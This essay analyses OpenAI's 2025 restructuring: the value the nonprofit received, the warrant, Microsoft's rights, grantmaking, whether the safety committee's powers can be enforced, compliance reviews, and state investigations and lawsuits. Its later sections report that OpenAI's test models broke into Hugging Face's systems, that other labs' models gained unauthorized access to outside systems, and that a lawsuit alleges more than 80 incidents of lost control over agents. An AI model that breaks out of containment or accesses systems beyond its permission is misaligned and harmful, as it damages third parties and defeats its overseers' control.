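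The reply is right about prices, so the old-terms column probably overstates what the nonprofit would have had. But the refund threat was weaker than it sounds. Mowshowitz asked why anyone who invested at a valuation below $200 billion would want their money back when the company was worth $500 billion. The promise to convert also came from an organization whose directors already owed the charity full value. If they hadn't yet settled what the charity would get in return when they promised investors that the caps would be removed, the investors' expectations don't show that the charity's price was fair.

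Altman gave a different reason for removing the caps. He wrote in May 2025 that they made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". More competition would make profits above the caps less likely, so the nonprofit would be giving up less. In Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Lovely answered that if the caps no longer mattered, investors would have had little reason to push to remove them. Lovely is right that investors must have seen some chance of reaching the caps, but even a small chance of a trillion-dollar windfall is worth bargaining for, so their push does not show how large that chance was.

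Professional advisers also reviewed the terms. Taylor said in 2024 that OpenAI's board was consulting independent financial and legal advisers, and Moelis advised Jennings. The best reason to doubt the critics' larger numbers is that Moelis, unlike the critics, worked for an official who could require OpenAI to disclose the caps and the terms of the warrant. But Jennings has published her conclusion without the valuation behind it, so outsiders can't see how likely Moelis thought OpenAI was to be worth a trillion dollars, which is the assumption that matters most.

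### What nonprofit-law scholars say control is worth

Lawyers disagree about whether the nonprofit should have been paid for its control as well as for its share of the profits. Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, told Transformer that a charity must be compensated for everything of value it loses, including control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at the investment firm Hangar Management, saw no legal duty to pay for control separately. Valuation specialists could not tell Transformer whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

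Lovely reports that Mowshowitz thought control alone should entitle the nonprofit to 20–40% of the company, before counting any profits above the caps. At a $500 billion valuation, that is $100–200 billion, so the 26% stake might have paid only for control. However, the nonprofit kept the powers to appoint the directors and halt releases, so anyone using Mowshowitz's range has to subtract the value of those powers. Critics who call them illusory would subtract little.

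In February 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, a rare outside price, when OpenAI was discussing a valuation of up to $300 billion. In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), Luigi Zingales said the bid set a floor that the board would struggle to go below. The nonprofit's final stake was worth more in dollars but was a smaller share of the company, 26% compared with about 32% for Musk's bid at a $300 billion valuation. The two aren't directly comparable, because Musk was also bidding for full control.

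Zingales proposed that the charity should get everything the company is worth today without new investment, and at least part of what new investment adds. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to OpenAI, because investors already had claims ahead of the nonprofit's. Chan Loui told him she found it hard to say which assets counted as charitable.

She also suggested that the nonprofit might do better to take less money and keep the power to stop unsafe development. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she called the nonprofit's position "pretty hard to compensate". On that view, a low price would matter less if the October 2025 controls worked. Mowshowitz was sympathetic but warned that organizations that give up financial rights tend to lose their control rights later.

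### The warrant

If OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, the warrant returns some of what the nonprofit lost. It pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 17% a year. From a starting value of $500 billion, OpenAI would have to reach at least $5 trillion, and more if it issues new shares. The Information reported that at $5 trillion the nonprofit could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars".

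In the simple model, if OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get about $4.7 trillion under the old terms, while its 26% stake would be worth $1.3 trillion. Warrant shares worth $500 billion would close about 15% of that gap. The warrant also adds nothing at valuations between $368 billion and $5 trillion, where the old terms were already better for the nonprofit.

Not For Private Gain raised the concern that a deadline would encourage the nonprofit to favor speed when the public might need caution. How serious this concern is depends on the warrant's exact wording, which OpenAI has not fully disclosed. Its public description mentions a tenfold increase "after 15 years". If only the price in year 15 counts, reaching the target early earns nothing extra. If the price can trigger the warrant at any time before the deadline, a nonprofit close to the target in year 14 would have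 a strong reason to hurry. The old structure also rewarded the nonprofit for enormous growth, but it had no deadline.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, describes a tax filing in which OpenAI valued the nonprofit's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025. The filing also listed $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares. These rights are probably the warrant, and if so, OpenAI valued the warrant at roughly another 5% of the company. Even with that amount added, under the model, the nonprofit is about $100 billion worse off at the company value the filing implies.

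The stake's value has probably grown since then. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that a diluted holding of 22.3% would be worth about $190 billion after OpenAI's March 2026 fundraising, which valued the company at $852 billion. Inside Philanthropy reports that OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026. A listing would replace these estimates with a market price.

### Microsoft's share and its rights to AGI

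Mowshowitz also suspected that Microsoft got part of what the nonprofit lost. OpenAI announced that Microsoft held 27% of the new company and would have held 32.5% without the recent funding rounds. Mowshowitz reasoned that if Microsoft owned 32.5% before the nonprofit received its 26%, it should have ended up with 32.5% of the remaining 74%, or about 24%. The extra three percentage points were worth roughly $15 billion.

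His calculation is correct only if the 32.5% excluded the nonprofit's stake. OpenAI described the figure as "as-converted", which may mean that it already included the nonprofit's new shares. New investment would then account for the whole fall from 32.5% to 27%. Mowshowitz said he had no inside information, and the published percentages are not enough to prove his suspicion.

Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology previously excluded AGI, and the nonprofit decided when OpenAI had achieved it. Now an independent panel must verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first.

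Not For Private Gain pointed out that the old exclusion had left OpenAI free not to commercialize AGI if that was best for humanity. It called the loss of nonprofit governance "poignant", while accepting that such a right would be hard to combine with a stock market listing. The advocacy group Encode had argued in a court brief that control over AGI was a "priceless" asset that the charity should not sell at any price. A court might not accept that argument, but money is a poor substitute for this right, because a charity with billions of dollars to give away cannot use them to keep a dangerous technology off the market.

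### How the nonprofit has spent its money

When the deal closed, OpenAI said the nonprofit would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. It gave no date for spending the money. The nonprofit had little experience of giving on this scale. OpenAI reported about $7.6 million in grants on the nonprofit's 2024 tax return. In 2025 the nonprofit awarded $40.5 million to 208 organizations for purposes such as job training and AI literacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

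In March 2026 the nonprofit announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain called this slow, since it was less than 1% of the nonprofit's assets, while a private foundation must pay out about 5%. It found the pace especially odd because Altman expected OpenAI to have AGI internally by the end of 2026. However, the 5% rule does not bind the nonprofit because it still qualifies as a public charity, as Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*

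Nearly all of the nonprofit's wealth is in shares of a company that has not yet gone public, and it began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand. To spend 5% of $190 billion, it would need $9.5 billion a year, probably from selling shares. A slow first year is therefore understandable, but the headline value of the stake is also a poor guide to what the charity can do soon. By December 2026 the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The New York Times. It had therefore approved the promised amount ahead of schedule.

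Critics also expect the giving to benefit the company. Lovely predicted in May 2025 that the nonprofit would largely buy OpenAI's services for other nonprofits and governments. Mowshowitz thought the nonprofit's first $50 million fund already looked like this, but he did not trace any grant money back to OpenAI. He considered medical research worthwhile but outside the mission. Not For Private Gain, however, judged all the nonprofit's funding areas consistent with the mission and praised the people hired to lead them. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, OpenAI says the nonprofit can give more as the company succeeds.

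More specifically, Not For Private Gain worries that the nonprofit might pay for things the company would otherwise buy itself. In June 2026 the nonprofit became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft, by contrast, appeared to contribute from their businesses. OpenAI's proposal that AI companies each give the U.S. government 5% of their equity could involve a much larger sum. OpenAI has not said whether its shares would come from the nonprofit. At the March 2026 valuation, 5% of the company was worth about $43 billion, more than a fifth of the nonprofit's estimated holding.

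## Can the safety commitments be enforced?

The nonprofit gave up most of its authority over the business but kept a special role in safety. Under Delaware's terms, the company's certificate of incorporation must require its directors to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can also order the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Not For Private Gain considers the mission-only rule the most important concession the attorneys general won.

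The rule excludes the profit motive but does not require caution. A director who wanted an early launch for commercial reasons could defend it on mission grounds by arguing that humanity benefits from getting a better model sooner. To find a breach, a judge would have to determine the director's actual motive. Records written at the time would help, and in November 2025 Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require them from the SSC for major decisions such as releasing a model.

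### What counts as a safety decision

Neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general have published a full definition of "safety and security". Under Delaware's terms, the phrase includes everything the SSC's members do in that role. This is partly circular, because the SSC's job is to oversee safety and security. The committee's powers must also match its practice before the recapitalization, which is apparently set out in a resolution of the nonprofit's board dated 15 September 2024. OpenAI has not released that resolution. The SSC's right to approve or reject the company's actions comes from a contract, and Not For Private Gain has also asked OpenAI to disclose the contract's wording.

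The definition of a safety issue affects what the directors can consider when they set a launch date. Suppose the company wants to release a model a week before a rival does, and its testers ask for three more weeks. The directors must ignore the sales they would lose by waiting if the choice of date is a safety issue, but they can weigh those sales once the model has passed its tests if only the results are. The SSC could order a delay on either reading, because the conditions expressly let it halt releases. The vague definition therefore does less harm here than critics fear, as long as someone tells the SSC what the testers asked for.

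A defense contract is harder to classify. Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", and installing a model on military systems is arguably deployment. But if the model is already on the market, there is no release to halt, and many objections to such a contract are ethical or political. If the company treats the contract as ordinary business, its directors can consider the revenue, and outsiders cannot check whether the company classified it correctly.

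OpenAI has already had to interpret its own unclear safety rules. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused it of breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was over the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the wording was "ambiguous" but rejected the accusation. OpenAI said the extra safeguards applied only if a model with high cyber risk could also work independently for long periods, and that this model could not. That reading may be correct, but OpenAI wrote the rule and then decided what it meant, and it could also decide what "safety and security" means.

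### The committee's staff and information

The SSC consists of part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. Only its chair is barred from sitting on the company's board. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. It also had no chief executive.

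The conditions require the company to give the nonprofit the personnel and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. OpenAI has not published the agreement that covers this support, so the SSC may have more help than outsiders know. But if that help comes from the company's employees, the SSC depends on the people it oversees to report problems. A few full-time staff who answered only to the nonprofit would reduce this dependence, and they would cost very little compared with the nonprofit's grants.

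### The promise to stop competing

The conditions also require the company to adopt the OpenAI Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safer rival that is close to AGI and start assisting it. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But Not For Private Gain pointed out that the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to appear to be legally binding.

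The attorneys general could still object if OpenAI dropped the Charter, because adopting it is one of their conditions. A shareholder would have a weaker case, since the directors would not have violated the certificate. Even an attorney general would struggle to show that the time had come for OpenAI to stop competing. The Charter's suggested trigger is a better-than-even chance that a competitor's project succeeds within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI itself would estimate that chance and judge whether the competitor shared its values. As of September 2026, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website, but the company had given little sign of how it would carry out the promise.

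### Who can go to court

The mission is meant to benefit everyone, but members of the public cannot sue to enforce it. Under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, directors owe no duty to people who merely have an interest in the company's public benefit.

Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. To claim that a PBC's directors failed to balance profit against the public benefit, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation. Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. A court might not apply these thresholds to the mission-only rule, since that rule replaces balancing. The greater obstacle is that investors have little reason to sue, because they would be asking the directors to ignore investors' returns.

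The nonprofit is the shareholder with the best reason to sue. It owns far more than 2%, and it could also try to enforce the SSC's contract. But because the two boards overlap, most of its directors would have to vote on whether to sue over their own conduct.

That leaves the attorneys general, who can act if OpenAI breaks the conditions. They can also act against the nonprofit's directors for breach of duty, for example if the SSC approved a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Soon after the deal closed, Jennings warned that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public".

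The Delaware attorney general's right to 21 days' notice covers only transactions that would reduce the nonprofit's rights, and it gives her time to go to court but no veto. OpenAI does not have to notify her before releasing a model. She relies mainly on regular meetings for news about safety, at least quarterly with the company's senior executives and twice a year with a committee of the nonprofit's board.

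Elon Musk sued OpenAI without the attorneys general and lost, but the 2026 trial in *Musk v. Altman* revealed evidence that had not become public under the conditions. That May, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition cited the trial in a letter asking Bonta to revisit the deal. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the nonprofit's governance protected them, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Orson Aguilar, a member of the coalition, said the evidence increasingly suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta, but the coalition did not identify those facts in its announcement. Proof that OpenAI had withheld them would give Bonta a strong reason to reopen the matter, because he had relied on OpenAI's information when he agreed not to object.

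### What the committee did in its first year

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter, that it has formally requested model delays twice. Kolter added that the committee's requests for more information had delayed a model many other times without a formal order, and that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony counts against the claim that the SSC is a rubber stamp, but he didn't say which models it delayed, for how long or why. Some of the delays may have happened before October 2025, since the committee already existed under the old structure. His account would be more reassuring if the delays had cost the company a lot of money or let a rival launch first.

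In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI realized its models were responsible only after Hugging Face reported the attack.

The incident showed that the two safety commitments do not fully fit the way OpenAI makes decisions. The mission-only rule binds directors, but employees made many of the decisions that Not For Private Gain criticized, including the decision to continue testing after warning signs. The group does not know whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier failures to contain the models. If nobody had, the directors may have fully obeyed the rule without preventing the attack. The SSC's best-known power was of little use because the models had not been released. The SSC could have applied its broader authority to oversee development and require safety measures to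 the tests, but only if it knew about them.

The attack alone doesn't prove that OpenAI's structure is to blame. Models from Anthropic and Meta, companies with different structures, also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during the same period, though Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's case the most serious. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. In August, OpenAI announced new safeguards and slowed model training while it updated the Preparedness Framework. It had not revised the framework since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the SSC's power to stop a release. It is not public whether the SSC asked for any of these changes.

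### The compliance reviews

Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026, just before Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board. It rated OpenAI on 20 commitments.

| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Unchanged mission; SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | SSC's contractual approval right; meetings with the attorneys general |
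| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule; resources for the nonprofit; majority of independent directors |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | Second director who serves only the nonprofit; annual public report |

The group found no definite breach of the commitments. But it usually presumed compliance because it saw no public sign of a violation, and many of these commitments are about private contracts, meetings and training. Outsiders could not confirm OpenAI's compliance with nine of its 20 commitments, including the one the group called uncertain. Two of the three possible violations bear directly on safety.

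*OpenAI Report Card*, published a month later, is harsher. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition probably wrote it. The report describes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its authors' own, and the coalition sent him a letter that month with nearly the same complaint about the board's independence. The report concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements on control but not their intent. It also accuses the company of dismantling its safety teams and removing safety from its mission.

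The accusation that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams is inconsistent about when this happened. One passage places the closures after the restructuring, and another spreads them over roughly two years. If the longer period is right, some of the teams were gone before the conditions existed. Closing a team also does not in itself breach the conditions, since they do not require the company to keep any particular team, although it could show that the company takes safety less seriously.

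The charge about the mission refers to the nonprofit's tax returns, which no longer use the word "safely" to describe it. Not For Private Gain nonetheless found the mission unchanged. Both findings can be correct because they concern different texts. OpenAI can rewrite the short description in a tax return, but the conditions protect the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter's 2018 version of that sentence did not contain "safely" either.

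When directors may consider only the mission, an explicit reference to safety in it would make a rushed release easier to challenge. The Charter partly makes up for the lack of one, since the company must use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, and long-term safety is among them.

OpenAI could answer many of these complaints in the annual public report that the conditions require. OpenAI had not published its first report when Not For Private Gain finished its review, more than seven weeks before the first anniversary of the deal. The group wanted the report to cover the SSC's staff, how the committee had used its powers, and what OpenAI had told the committee about safety incidents. A report on progress toward the mission could omit all of that and still appear to meet the condition. Safety disclosures were already in dispute that September, when The Midas Project said OpenAI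 had released new models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### The state investigations

Both attorneys general responded to the Hugging Face attack by subpoenaing OpenAI. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served his subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Jennings's office also served one, Baker reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). A subpoena compels OpenAI to provide information, but it is not a finding that OpenAI broke the conditions.

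On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company. A year earlier, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he had said that the concessions his office had secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". His lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, describes a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to provide details about all the incidents it knew of.

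OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on the suit.

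The lawsuit weakens the criticism that the attorneys general would lose interest once the deal closed. It does much less to show that the conditions work, because Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could use against a company that had never been a charity. Other states that had not negotiated any conditions also responded. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, reports that a group of attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop the testing behind the breach until it could show the testing was safe.

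If Bonta's account of the subpoenas is accurate, it also supports the critics' complaint about secrecy. The conditions promise the attorneys general timely information through regular meetings, yet Bonta says he could not get full answers even with a subpoena. He is asking a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, even though the SSC already had authority to require safety measures during development.

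Bonta may have chosen these laws because violations of them are easier to prove. He can try to prove from what OpenAI did and said that its testing endangered the public or that its assurances misled people. To prove a breach of the mission-only rule, he would also need evidence of what OpenAI's directors considered.
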